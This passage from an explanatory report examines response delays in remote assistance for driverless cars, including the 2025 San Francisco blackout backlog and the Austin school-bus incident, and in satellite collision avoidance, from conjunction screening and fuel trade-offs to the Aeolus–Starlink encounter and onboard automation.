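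These thresholds are for a single controller that was not very precise. Even with no added delay, its 95th-percentile distance from the reference path was 2.3 m. A person could anticipate the car's movement and slow down for a bend, but would also need time to react. The finding that there is a sharp limit probably applies to human drivers better than the exact thresholds do.

*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (Ding and Eskandarian, 2026) reports road tests in which a person drove a one-tenth-scale car over a 4G network, using a gaming wheel and a video feed that arrived about 300 milliseconds late. Commands normally took about 100 milliseconds to reach the car, and the researchers increased this delay to as much as 500. In lane changes at 1.2 m/s, the car ended up with a wheel over the lane border when the command delay was 400 or 500 milliseconds, but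 not when it was 300 or less. At roughly half that speed, it didn't cross the border at any delay tested. Each result is an average of only three trials.

The researchers then added a control system that kept every wheel at least 20 cm inside the lane. It encodes the signals so that delay on the link cannot make the system unstable, while a small neural network in the car corrects for wind and slopes. They proved that the tracking error stays within a limit that does not grow with the delay, provided that the commands stay within bounds and the operator's own behaviour does not destabilise the system. This helps with steering, but it doesn't make the operator's view any newer, so a car can follow its commands accurately and still hit a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the camera recorded the last image the operator saw.

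### What the companies reported

Senator Markey asked seven companies for the average and worst-case times of two steps: from a car's request until a person starts to deal with it, and from the person's input until the car carries it out. The first step would include any time in a queue. Most of the figures he received cover only the link. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey gives these one-way latencies:

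| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | none published |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | none published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | none published |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | none published |
| Zoox | none published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | none given | none given |
| Tesla | none given | none given |

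Tesla's silence is the most awkward because it is the company that permits remote driving at up to 10 mph, and link latency matters most when a person is driving remotely. Aurora argued that the number was irrelevant. According to Interiano, its trucks must remain safe even if no specialist responds, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Waymo's workers abroad are in the Philippines. Waymo argued that network routes affect latency much more than distance does, because its two US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figures show a longer delay from abroad. Both points have some merit. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal takes at least 55 milliseconds to cover the roughly 11,000 km from San Francisco to Manila. Distance alone could therefore account for about half of the extra 100 milliseconds.

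The difference is small compared with the time a complete answer takes. In its letter to the senator, Waymo said the average time between requesting and receiving advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission both ways and the worker's time to review the scene and respond. Waymo did not give an exact average or say how long the slowest answers take.

### From request to answer

Waymo's letter describes a pool of workers who respond to requests from the cars' software rather than watching the cars continuously. The software may send a request even when it could confidently proceed alone. The system assigns each request to a free worker with the right certification. Some tasks are as simple as checking that the cabin is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. The worker then returns to the pool, and their next request may come from a different car.

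While the car waits, its software keeps working on the problem. Waymo says the software resolves "a vast majority" of requests before a worker answers. This makes the number of requests a poor measure of how much the cars depend on people, which is one reason Waymo gave for not disclosing it. A count of the cases in which the car could not continue without an answer would be informative, but Waymo didn't disclose that either. None of the seven companies told the senator how often its vehicles need help.

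Motional, whose cars more often stop before requesting help, reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%, which Motional credits to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. The mix of problems has changed, but without the total number of interactions, it is unclear whether the cars need help less often.

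According to Waymo, about 70 workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. The 70 include a US team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer may be available for ordinary questions.

### Is a slow answer dangerous if the car can reject it?

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the range of latencies shows that each company sets its own safety threshold, without a federal standard. The office is concerned that a worker with outdated information could leave a car in a dangerous situation. It also notes that several companies design their cars to pull over if they can't reach a worker in time, which it takes as a sign that the cars rely on timely human advice.

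The companies reply that the car never depends on a remote worker to avoid a collision, because its software keeps control of braking and steering while it waits and can reject the worker's advice. Waymo says its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a worker confirms the collision. Zoox told the senator that even if a worker's video is out of date, its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality".

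The companies have the better argument on link latency. The 300-millisecond figure comes from research on remote driving, and Markey's office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. May Mobility's worst-case latency of 500 milliseconds would add a second to the round trip, which should matter little when a stationary car is waiting for advice about a closed road.

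Their reply is weaker on the consequences of waiting, because the ability to reject bad advice doesn't help a car that is still waiting for advice. A car that stops in a traffic lane until a worker answers may avoid hitting anything but still block an ambulance.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the electricity company PG&E cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm its decision. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages.

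This time, too many cars needed confirmation at once, which created a backlog of requests. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported in 2026 that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

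In at least 63 cases, a car could not return by itself and someone had to retrieve it manually. The city's first responders handled at least two of these cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Waymo apologised at a hearing held by a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026. It explained that the surge in requests had slowed both its remote workers and its hotline for first responders. City officials said Waymo's responses to emergency staff had been unacceptably slow, taking almost an hour in one case. Both sides agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move its disabled cars.

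According to the SFCTA, Waymo's representatives at the hearing declined to say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars there were for each remote worker, or when the company would increase its capacity to respond. Without the durations, the count of 1,500 stalled cars is hard to interpret, because it could include both cars that paused briefly and cars that blocked a lane for an hour.

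The blackout also shows why it matters what a car does while it waits. A car that stands at a dark traffic light until a worker confirms its decision is working under approval before action, even though Waymo describes its workers as giving advice. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith says he thinks Level 3 is arguably a better description than Level 4 if a car stops in an active lane to wait for help in a way that a human driver would not.

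### Why the backlog grew

A queue can grow quickly when cars send requests faster than workers can clear them. If all 70 workers are available and each request takes 30 seconds, they can clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,500 cars each send one request every six minutes, 250 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows by 110 a minute.

- Backlog after 10 minutes: 110 × 10 = 1,100 requests
- Wait for a request that arrives then: 1,100 / 140 ≈ 8 minutes

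Neither the request rate nor the 30 seconds comes from Waymo, which has not disclosed the real figures. The calculation also assumes that the workers answer in order and that no car withdraws its request.

The delay continues after the surge ends. If the request rate falls to 100 a minute after those first 10 minutes, the workers shorten the queue by only 40 requests a minute and need another 27 minutes to clear it. Slower handling also lengthens the wait. If each request takes a minute because the junctions are crowded and confusing, capacity halves to 70 a minute. The backlog after 10 minutes is 1,800, and a new request waits about 26 minutes.

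A team this large can seem well staffed until it is almost at its limit. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary around an average of 30 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about one second when the workers are busy 90% of the time, and about 40 seconds when they are busy 99% of the time. If requests arrive faster than the team can handle them, the queue keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts. Months of prompt answers are therefore weak evidence of how the same team will cope with a blackout.

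Real operations may do worse than this calculation suggests. Workers can take only the types of request they are certified for, so some may be idle while others have a queue. Requests during a blackout also arrive together because they share a cause, and each stalled car can create new problems for the cars behind it. Soon after the blackout, Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of workers would cause. Waymo reported a backlog, which supports part of his explanation but does not show whether the sorting was at fault.

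To reduce the number of requests, Waymo has since begun giving its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. By the time of the hearing, it had also trained its hotline staff further and introduced a form of triage for operational problems. In the example above, halving the requests to 125 a minute would prevent the backlog. Triage could allow workers to help a car blocking a fire engine before one in a quiet side street, though it would not shorten the total queue.

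Software might help with this sorting. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assistant that gives each car an urgency score from 0 to 10 and summarises the scene for the worker. The summary is meant to help workers understand what is happening faster when they switch to an unfamiliar car. Each car sends about 40 kB of data on lanes, nearby objects and its planned path, instead of about 25 MB of raw images. In laboratory tests on a public 5G network, this cut the transmission delay from 800–1,000 milliseconds to 80–200.

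The assistant takes an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, which is more time than the smaller messages save. The delay could still be worthwhile if the assistant saves the worker time or moves an urgent case up the queue. The scoring scale may be a bigger problem in a blackout. A score of 5 means a plan is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is an immediate safety problem, so a car standing still at a dark junction might score only 5 even if an ambulance were stuck behind it. Peng and colleagues trained and tested the assistant on recorded driving scenes, many of them with artificially flawed plans, but did not test it on a real queue.

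### When advice goes out of date

Advice can also go out of date between the worker's last look at the scene and the moment the car acts. By Motional's figures, if the worker watches live video until answering, the advice is based on a scene that is 0.38 seconds old when the car receives it. If the worker instead studies a single still image for five seconds, the scene is about 5.4 seconds old. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s travels about 2 m in the first case and 27 m in the second. Time in the queue matters less here, provided the worker sees a live view on opening the request.

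Simulations by Xie and colleagues suggest that a good display can quickly become less useful as the delay grows. The ninefold reduction in collisions mentioned earlier, from 81% to 9%, was for right turns with a delay of 200 milliseconds. At 400 milliseconds, the rate fell only from 97% to 73%. The researchers used a rule instead of a person to hold the car back whenever the displayed collision probability exceeded 30%. They mapped the risk for delays of up to 2.5 seconds, but gave collision rates only for delays of up to 400 milliseconds, while a real worker needs seconds to respond.

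The car's software can catch some outdated advice before acting on it. Commands can carry an expiry time, after which the car ignores them. May Mobility told the senator that it blocks expired commands this way. The software can also check whether the advice is still physically possible. In the system designed by Xie and colleagues, the car rejects a suggested point on the road that it has already passed or can no longer reach.

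The most important check is to look at the road again just before moving. Motional says that its software reassesses the surroundings at that point and does not proceed if, for example, an object is in the planned path. Waymo's letter describes a case in which a car delayed taking a worker's suggested route because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. The car correctly waited until the road was clear, because the worker's advice was briefly out of date.

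Waymo says that with every software release it tests whether its cars can refuse unsafe path suggestions. The companies have not published how often their cars reject advice or accept advice they should have rejected. Rejecting too many suggestions also causes problems, because a car that rejects every one stays where it is, as if the worker had never replied. Smith raised the possibility that during the blackout the workers had no suggestion the cars would accept.

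### The wrong answer in Austin

These checks work best when the car can detect the problem on its own. In the Austin case, the software had low confidence about whether the school bus's signals were active, and the remote worker gave the wrong answer. The road beside the bus may well have been clear, so a check for obstacles could have found nothing wrong. To reject the answer, the software would have needed enough confidence in its own reading of the signals to overrule the worker.

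A slow connection, which Markey's office had raised as a possibility, is an unlikely explanation given the sequence the NTSB published. The car sent its question after stopping for the bus, and the stop arms were still out when it drove on. The correct answer therefore appears to have been "yes" throughout, so even a picture a few seconds old should have led the worker to it. The worker was also in Michigan, on the faster of Waymo's two links, although the NTSB does not give the latency for this request.

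Other drivers made the same mistake. Three cars passed the bus after the Waymo car stopped, and a fourth passed after the Waymo sent its question. The Waymo then passed the bus and the car behind it followed, for a total of six vehicles. The passing traffic may have made it look as if the bus had finished loading, but the NTSB has not said what the worker saw or why the worker answered "No".

Pressure to answer quickly is another possible factor. Waymo told the senator that it measures its workers on both correctness and handling time, and that a worker who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they have retrained. Taking a few more seconds over the bus would have done very little harm, because the car was stationary and the law required it to stay there. A company could give workers more time on questions where waiting is safe, or ask a second worker to confirm any answer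 that would send a car past a school bus.

The Austin incident was one of several. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, began examining Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The Austin incident happened about a month later, and the school district reported another one two days after that. As of September 2026, the NTSB still described its account as preliminary and had not named a probable cause.

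## How much time do satellite operators have to avoid a collision?

When satellite operators have to decide whether to move a satellite, the possible collision may be about a day away, or only a few hours. They may hear of a conjunction (a predicted close approach to another object) a week ahead, but they spend most of that week waiting for better tracking data. The satellite cannot stop and wait safely for their answer, as a driverless car often can. In low Earth orbit, it travels at nearly 8 km/s and circles the planet in about 90 minutes, and it can avoid another object only by changing its path slightly beforehand.

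### From the first warning to the burn

Every warning starts with tracking. The US military uses a worldwide network of radars and telescopes to keep a catalogue of objects larger than about 10 cm in low orbit. According to NASA's best-practice handbook (2026), nobody can simply order more observations of a worrying object. Most of the sensors have other duties, and bad weather or equipment faults can also prevent observations.

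US analysts compare the predicted path of each working satellite with the catalogue, a step called screening. NASA advises operators of satellites in low orbit to submit their own seven-day forecasts for screening, including planned manoeuvres. If the analysts predict that another object will enter a set volume around the satellite's path, they issue a conjunction data message with the time of closest approach, the predicted miss distance, both objects' positions and velocities, and the uncertainty in those figures. The volume is much larger than the region of real danger, so *CAMmary*, a review of avoidance methods (Pavanello, De Maria and colleagues, 2025), describes these messages as proximity alerts rather than collision warnings.

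New messages arrive about every eight hours, and the operator's team recalculates the probability of collision each time. The decision to move the satellite depends on the probability at what NASA calls the manoeuvre commitment point, the last moment when the team can decide to move and still have time to do it. The following example shows when that point can fall if the closest approach is at noon on Friday. The screening delay is NASA's worst case, and the other times are illustrative.

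| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Thursday 12:00 | The team decides to prepare a manoeuvre and starts designing it |
| Thursday 14:00 | The team submits the new path for screening, just too late for the current run |
| Friday 06:00 | The screening results arrive, 16 hours later |
| Friday 08:00 | The team makes the final go/no-go decision and uploads the commands as the satellite passes over a ground station |
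| Friday 11:15 | The satellite fires its thrusters, half an orbit before the encounter |
| Friday 12:00 | Closest approach |

The burn may take only minutes, but the team has to start work 24 hours ahead. They spend most of that time checking that the new path is safe. NASA recommends a manoeuvre that cuts the original collision probability to about 1 in 300,000 without raising the probability for any other object above 1 in 10,000. Finding one can take several attempts. *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC* (Schaus, Weber and colleagues, 2025) describes cases at the European Space Agency (ESA) in which a manoeuvre to avoid one object raised the risk from another above the threshold, so analysts had to redesign it by hand.

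ESA's software builds a small local catalogue from the objects named in recent messages and checks minor manoeuvres against it, so the team doesn't have to wait for an extra US screening. *ESA's Collision Avoidance Service* (Merz, Siminski and colleagues, 2021) adds that the team can often prepare a manoeuvre in detail and leave the final go/no-go decision until later, in case the burn can be cancelled.

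Operators who wait for the latest data can run short of time. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) notes that postponing the decision often leaves just a few hours for the final analysis, approval and upload. The data can also be out of date. In an example from NASA, an operator at noon submits a forecast that starts from the satellite's position at the previous midnight. If screening takes 8 hours and analysis another 2, the forecast is 22 hours old before anyone can act on it.

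### How likely is a collision?

The probability of collision depends on the predicted miss distance, the uncertainty in the two objects' positions, and their combined size. Analysts picture the encounter on a plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion. The uncertainty forms a cloud of possible positions on that plane, centred on the predicted miss. A collision occurs if the true position falls inside a circle whose radius is the sum of the two objects' radii, so the probability is the share of the cloud inside the circle.

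If the cloud is round and much larger than the objects, the probability is roughly

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where R is the combined radius, d is the predicted miss distance and σ is the standard deviation of the position error in each direction. This is a simple case of an approximation used by Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*. Real clouds are usually long and thin, which makes the direction of the miss important too.

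Suppose that the combined radius is 10 m and the predicted miss distance stays at 200 m while tracking improves.

| Position uncertainty (σ) | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 1 in 80,000 |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 20,000 |
| 500 m | 1 in 5,400 |
| 141 m | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100 m | 1 in 1,500 |
| 50 m | 1 in 150,000 |

The probability rises at first because the cloud contracts around a point only 200 m from a collision, so more of it lies inside the circle. It peaks when σ is about 0.7 times the miss distance. After that, the cloud becomes too small to reach the circle and the probability falls sharply. An operator who saw only the first four rows would think the danger was growing steadily, although the predicted miss distance never changed.

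In the dilution region, uncertainty about where the objects will be is so large that adding more of it lowers the calculated probability of collision. A low probability can therefore mean either that a collision is unlikely or that the objects' future positions are poorly known. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019) treat this ambiguity as a known deficiency of the measure in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*.

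One remedy is to use the highest collision probability that any plausible uncertainty would give, which is 1 in 1,100 in the example. Another is to require that the predicted miss lie outside a region that contains, say, 99.9% of the possible errors. Merz and colleagues report that the second approach would require many more manoeuvres. They also give an argument for making no adjustment, which is that operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track and could accept the risk from poorly tracked debris in the same way. That seems reasonable if no better data are coming, but less convincing if another radar observation before the commitment point could settle the question.

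### Where the threshold comes from

Both agencies commonly use a collision probability threshold of 1 in 10,000. ESA derives it by weighing risk against workload. In a presentation on the agency's practice, Funke, Bastida Virgili and colleagues (2018) describe a typical management goal of cutting a satellite's accumulated collision probability by 90%. This typically requires a threshold of 1 in 10,000 one day before closest approach, which results in one to three manoeuvres a year.

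The "one day before" in the rule matters because the same encounter could produce a very different probability five days ahead, when uncertainty is usually larger. NASA says cautious operators can choose a lower threshold, such as 1 in 100,000. It also suggests that operators with too many alarms to handle could accept a higher probability for collisions that would create little debris.

### Why most alarms fade

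Even at the threshold, a collision is very unlikely. If the probabilities are accurate, only one in 10,000 conjunctions rated at exactly 1 in 10,000 would end in a collision if no satellite maneuvered. Operators with perfect tracking could rule out the other 9,999, and in practice they can rule out many of them because the uncertainty usually shrinks as the encounter gets closer.

Much of this improvement comes from shorter forecasts. A small error in an object's speed produces an error in its orbital period, so the position error along the orbit keeps growing. Merz and colleagues estimate the growth after an imprecise burn as three times the speed error multiplied by the elapsed time, and the same relation applies to an error in a tracked object's speed along its orbit. An error of 1 mm/s becomes about 32 m after three hours, 260 m after one day and 1.8 km after seven days. A week ahead,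 operators may be unable to tell a collision from a one-kilometre miss, but on the last day they often can.

Air resistance adds to the error, especially in lower orbits, where the atmosphere is denser and its drag is hard to predict. For satellites that come below 500 km, NASA recommends three new forecasts a day instead of one.

According to *Markov Decision Processes for Satellite Maneuver Planning and Collision Avoidance* (2025), waiting for an update often makes a manoeuvre unnecessary because the collision probability falls below the threshold. But sometimes the probability stays above it, and the satellite has to make a later manoeuvre that uses more fuel.

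### What waiting costs

A satellite can avoid a collision by reaching the crossing point slightly earlier or later than predicted. A short burn in the direction of travel raises its orbit a little. The higher orbit takes longer to complete, so the satellite gradually falls behind its old schedule. In a nearly circular orbit, a speed increase of one part in a million makes each orbit about three parts in a million longer. The distance it falls behind is therefore

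along-track shift ≈ 3 × speed change × elapsed time

For a burn of 1 cm/s:

- After 24 hours: 3 × 0.01 m/s × 86,400 s ≈ 2.6 km
- After 3 hours: 3 × 0.01 m/s × 10,800 s ≈ 0.32 km

This approximation holds for a small, brief burn in a nearly circular orbit without drag. It omits the satellite's back-and-forth movement within each orbit, which is at most about 34 m for a 1 cm/s burn in a 90-minute orbit.

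Moving a satellite by 1 km takes a burn of 3.9 mm/s a day before the possible collision, but 31 mm/s three hours before. For a 300 kg satellite with the type of chemical thruster that Ferrara and colleagues assume, the earlier burn uses about 0.4 g of propellant and the later one about 3.1 g. Returning to the original orbit takes a second burn, which roughly doubles both amounts. The amounts are tiny, but satellites normally cannot refuel, and a larger manoeuvre may disrupt a satellite's work more.

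A manoeuvre 3 hours before the encounter uses eight times as much fuel as one 24 hours before, so waiting saves fuel on average if the chance that the alarm persists is less than one in eight. This assumes that the satellite needs the same shift in both cases, although lower uncertainty may allow a smaller shift later. NASA offers no general formula for the choice and says that practical matters, such as whether staff will be available for a late manoeuvre, often decide it.

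### Why height behaves differently

A satellite can also pass above or below the other object. This separation in height, called radial separation, doesn't build up with time. A forward burn puts the satellite into a slightly oval orbit. The satellite is highest on the opposite side of the Earth from the burn and returns to its starting height after each orbit. The table shows the effect of a 1 cm/s burn in a 90-minute orbit.

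| Time since the burn | Along-track shift | Gain in height |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 81 m | 34 m |
| 90 minutes | 162 m | 0 m |
| 3 hours | 324 m | 0 m |
| 24 hours | 2,592 m | 0 m |
| 24 hours 45 minutes | 2,673 m | 34 m |

An operator who avoids a collision by changing the satellite's height can therefore wait until half an orbit before the encounter without needing a larger burn. Schaus and colleagues show ESA's planning software testing burns of different sizes at this point. The software can also test burns three or five half-orbits ahead, which would also put the satellite at its highest point during the encounter.

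Changing a satellite's height takes more fuel per metre than shifting it along its orbit, but each metre may reduce the risk of collision more. A debris object's position along its orbit is usually far less certain than its height, so a satellite that passes a few hundred metres above it may be safe even if the debris arrives earlier or later than predicted. The benefit of an along-track shift also depends on the direction of approach. If two satellites meet head-on, delaying one changes where they meet but not how close they come. If they travel at the same speed and cross at a right angle, about 70% of the shift counts towards the miss distance.

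### Does moving early save fuel?

Ferrara and colleagues tested whether software could learn when to move a satellite before the usual deadline. They modelled the decision as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which what happens next depends only on the current situation, the action chosen and chance. The satellite receives up to 21 messages, about eight hours apart, and after each one it can wait or begin its manoeuvre. The software's inputs are the time remaining, the predicted miss distance and the uncertainty in the debris's position along its orbit. Training penalised fuel use and a high final collision risk, and the standard version weighted risk three times as heavily as fuel.

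The historical data came from a machine-learning competition run by ESA, which collected the data between 2015 and 2019. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020) describes the dataset. Ferrara and colleagues used 161,124 messages about 11,155 conjunctions, of which only 3% were high-risk. They also generated artificial conjunctions with similar statistical patterns. They compared the learned policy with a simple rule of waiting until 24 hours before closest approach to decide.

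| Conjunctions | Policy | Total propellant | Average per manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Learned | 0.7 kg | 2.2 g |
| Artificial | 24-hour cut-off | 1.1 kg | 4.7 g |
| Historical | Learned | 0.7 kg | 3.1 g |
| Historical | 24-hour cut-off | 0.6 kg | 4.7 g |

On the historical conjunctions, the learned policy used about a third less propellant per manoeuvre than the cut-off rule, but slightly more in total. Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that it made roughly 230 manoeuvres, against 130 for the cut-off rule. The extra manoeuvres used more propellant than the policy saved by moving early. The total is the more useful figure for an operator because every burn uses propellant, and on real data it favours waiting.

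The safety results are also mixed. According to the paper's abstract, the learned policy keeps collision risk at least as low as the cut-off rule does. In the standard test with artificial data, more than 80% of the manoeuvres under each policy were for truly high-risk conjunctions, although the cut-off rule made fewer unnecessary ones. But when the researchers varied the weight given to fuel, the learned policy moved the satellite less often than the cut-off rule in high-risk cases and more often in low-risk ones. A policy that does this wastes fuel and misses dangerous encounters, so the safety claim needs further testing.

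The model is also much simpler than real operations. It assumes circular orbits, ignores drag, and treats the miss distance and its uncertainty as unrelated. It assumes every satellite can change speed instantly, while most satellites in low orbit have weak thrusters that need longer to act. It also assumes the new path never creates another conjunction, although real operators spend much of the last day checking for one.

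The fuel figures are probably higher than what a real satellite would use. The model appears to allow one orbit of drift for each remaining message, so a burn 24 hours ahead has only three orbits to take effect. A satellite in low orbit completes about 15 in that time. This affects both policies, so the comparison between them may still hold.

### Aeolus and Starlink 44

When both objects can manoeuvre, the operators also have to wait for each other. On 2 September 2019, ESA moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid SpaceX's Starlink 44. ESA (2019) says US data had suggested a possible conjunction about a week earlier. ESA contacted SpaceX on 28 August, and SpaceX replied within a day that it had no plan to act at that point.

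The collision probability first passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 on Thursday evening, about three and a half days before the encounter. ESA prepared a manoeuvre but kept watching the data. On Sunday, with the probability at about 1 in 1,000, the team finally decided to go ahead and sent the commands. Aeolus fired its thrusters at 10:14, 10:17 and 10:18 UTC on Monday, half an orbit before the predicted closest approach at 11:02. The team made contact with the satellite about half an hour after the encounter and confirmed that it was unharmed.

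The manoeuvre raised Aeolus's altitude by 350 m. By the approximation above, a burn must change the satellite's speed by about 10 cm/s to raise it that much half an orbit later.

SpaceX said its operator missed ESA's later messages because of a fault in its on-call paging system, whereas some news reports criticised the company for refusing to move its satellite. According to SpaceX's statement, reproduced in SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, the two teams last exchanged emails on 28 August, when the collision probability was about 1 in 45,000 and both considered a manoeuvre unnecessary. The probability later rose to about 1 in 600. SpaceX said that if its operator had seen the messages, it would have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

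SpaceX's operator therefore missed several days of increasingly urgent messages. No harm followed, partly because ESA could act alone and partly because SpaceX had already said it did not plan to move. ESA found this useful because it could predict where Starlink 44 would be and plan around it. If the Starlink operator had noticed the rising probability and moved without telling ESA, both satellites could have climbed by the same 350 m and still collided.

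NASA advises the two operators to agree which satellite will move and to keep the other on its published path until the encounter is over. It also advises each operator to have someone reachable day and night. The team that protects ESA's Sentinel satellites has a dedicated on-call phone that receives automated alerts, but such a system can fail without the other operator knowing, as in the Aeolus case. A sender who gets no reply can't tell whether the other team is still deciding or never received the message.

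Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, called the email exchange archaic and said nobody was at fault. ESA has since worked on automated coordination, including in its CREAM programme, which the next section covers.

### When the warning comes late

Some conjunctions give operators much less than a week. This can happen after a large manoeuvre, because thrusters never deliver exactly the planned push and the satellite's new path is uncertain at first. Merz and colleagues describe how this uncertainty can lower the calculated collision probabilities for later encounters, making those encounters look harmless. When new position data reduce the uncertainty, a probability can suddenly jump above the threshold with too little time left to react. ESA faced this problem with Sentinel-3B in 2018, when the satellite needed burns of up to about 2 m/s to reach its working orbit.

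*Aerodynamic Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Very Low Earth Orbit* (2026) studies close approaches in which a satellite can start manoeuvring only a few orbits beforehand. In very low Earth orbit, the air is dense enough for a satellite to change its path using lift and drag. In the fastest manoeuvres studied, the satellite keeps adjusting its path until the closest approach.

Three orbits take about four and a half hours. A 1 cm/s burn at the start of that period would shift a satellite by nearly 500 m, so avoiding a collision is still physically possible. But the team in the Friday example needed 24 hours, mostly to screen the new path. An operator can respond to a late warning only by shortening that process, for example by checking the path against a local catalogue or preparing a manoeuvre before the probability crosses the threshold.

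### After a break-up

When a satellite explodes or collides with something, operators of other satellites may get no warning that a fragment is approaching. Screening compares a satellite's path with those of catalogued objects, and new fragments are not in the catalogue yet. Sensors first have to detect each fragment and observe it several times, and analysts have to work out which observations belong to which fragment. They cannot issue a usable conjunction message until they have a reliable orbit for the fragment.

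Meanwhile the cloud keeps spreading. On every orbit, a fragment thrown forward at 10 m/s falls about 160 km further behind where the original object would have been, and one thrown forward at 100 m/s falls behind ten times as fast. At first, the fragments all pass close to the point of the break-up on each orbit, so an operator can identify a region of increased risk, but can't tell from this which fragment to avoid or whether a manoeuvre would move the satellite out of danger or into it.

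The first messages about a new fragment may not help much because they are based on few observations. The uncertainty is large, which can make the calculated probability of collision misleadingly low. NASA warns against acting on forecasts that extend too far beyond the observations behind them, because a manoeuvre based on poor data could make the situation worse.

Many fragments cannot be tracked. Pavanello and colleagues cite ESA estimates of about 35,000 tracked objects larger than 10 cm, and around 900,000 between 1 and 10 cm that are hard to detect but large enough to threaten a working satellite. For nearly all of these smaller objects, operators receive no warning message and so have no chance to respond.

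## What changes when software decides the satellite's manoeuvre?

Software can cut the preparation for a satellite manoeuvre from a day to a few hours. Most of the time saved comes from checking new paths faster, and some comes from letting the satellite act without waiting to pass over a ground station. People set the rules that the software follows instead of approving each manoeuvre. Automation also creates a new danger, because two automated satellites can each move based on an old prediction of where the other will be.

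### Which delays can software remove?

The 24 hours in the Friday example break down as follows.

| Part of the process | Time | What automation can change |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the manoeuvre | 2 h | Ground software can start as soon as a warning arrives |
| Waiting for screening of the new path | 16 h | An on-demand screening service can answer within minutes |
| Final decision and upload | 2 h | The satellite can decide by itself, without a ground station pass |
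| Waiting for the planned burn | 3 h 15 min | The satellite can use this time to decide on newer data |
| Drifting to a safe height | 45 min | Nothing, because the orbit sets this time |

Only the third and fourth rows need a decision on board, and even that depends on the communication link. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues point out in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that if a satellite is in almost constant contact with the ground, it hardly matters whether the calculations are done on board or on the ground. Onboard decisions save the most time for satellites that are often out of contact.

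ESA's CREAM programme (Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation) works on both kinds of automation. *A Modular and Scalable Collision Avoidance System for Enhanced Satellite Autonomy*, by Oliveira, Lourenço and colleagues, describes ground software that automatically assesses risk and designs manoeuvres, and an onboard system for "late commanding", in which the satellite triggers the manoeuvre itself. Another CREAM project is developing a way for operators to agree which satellite should move.

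They compare four ways to divide the work:

1. The ground does everything, as in the Friday example.
2. The ground uploads a finished manoeuvre. Shortly before the burn, the satellite uses its latest position to decide whether it still needs to move.
3. The ground uploads several manoeuvres, and the satellite combines them to suit the latest data.
4. The ground regularly uploads a small catalogue of nearby objects, and the satellite assesses the risk and designs the manoeuvre itself.

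Under the second option, staff still design and check the manoeuvre a day ahead, but the satellite can cancel it if the risk falls in the final hours.

In options 2 to 4, the ground carries out the first steps and the satellite does the rest. Earlier CREAM work found that if the satellite has to check back with the ground after an onboard step, the process takes nearly as long as doing everything on the ground. Staff need time to decide, and the satellite has to wait for its next contact. Oliveira and colleagues therefore leave out an arrangement in which the satellite designs a manoeuvre and people can then approve or cancel it.

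As of April 2025, the late-commanding system ran on a computer board and the coordination system was still in development. A small satellite meant to demonstrate the technology in orbit was in early planning. The best evidence from actual operations comes from Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation.

### How a Starlink satellite decides

Hejduk and colleagues, including SpaceX engineers, described the Starlink system in 2023. The US screened the satellites' paths every eight hours, using a deliberately large screening volume, so the conjunction messages also covered objects that a satellite would approach only if it changed course. SpaceX sent this information to the satellite, which could use it to check alternative paths by itself.

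About every ten minutes, the satellite's software then went through these steps:

1. Calculate the current position and predict the path for the next 48 hours.
2. Check whether the path stays within the satellite's assigned slot, and plan a burn if it doesn't.
3. Compare the path with the uploaded messages about other objects.
4. If the collision risk is too high, change the path until it is acceptable.
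5. Send the new plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

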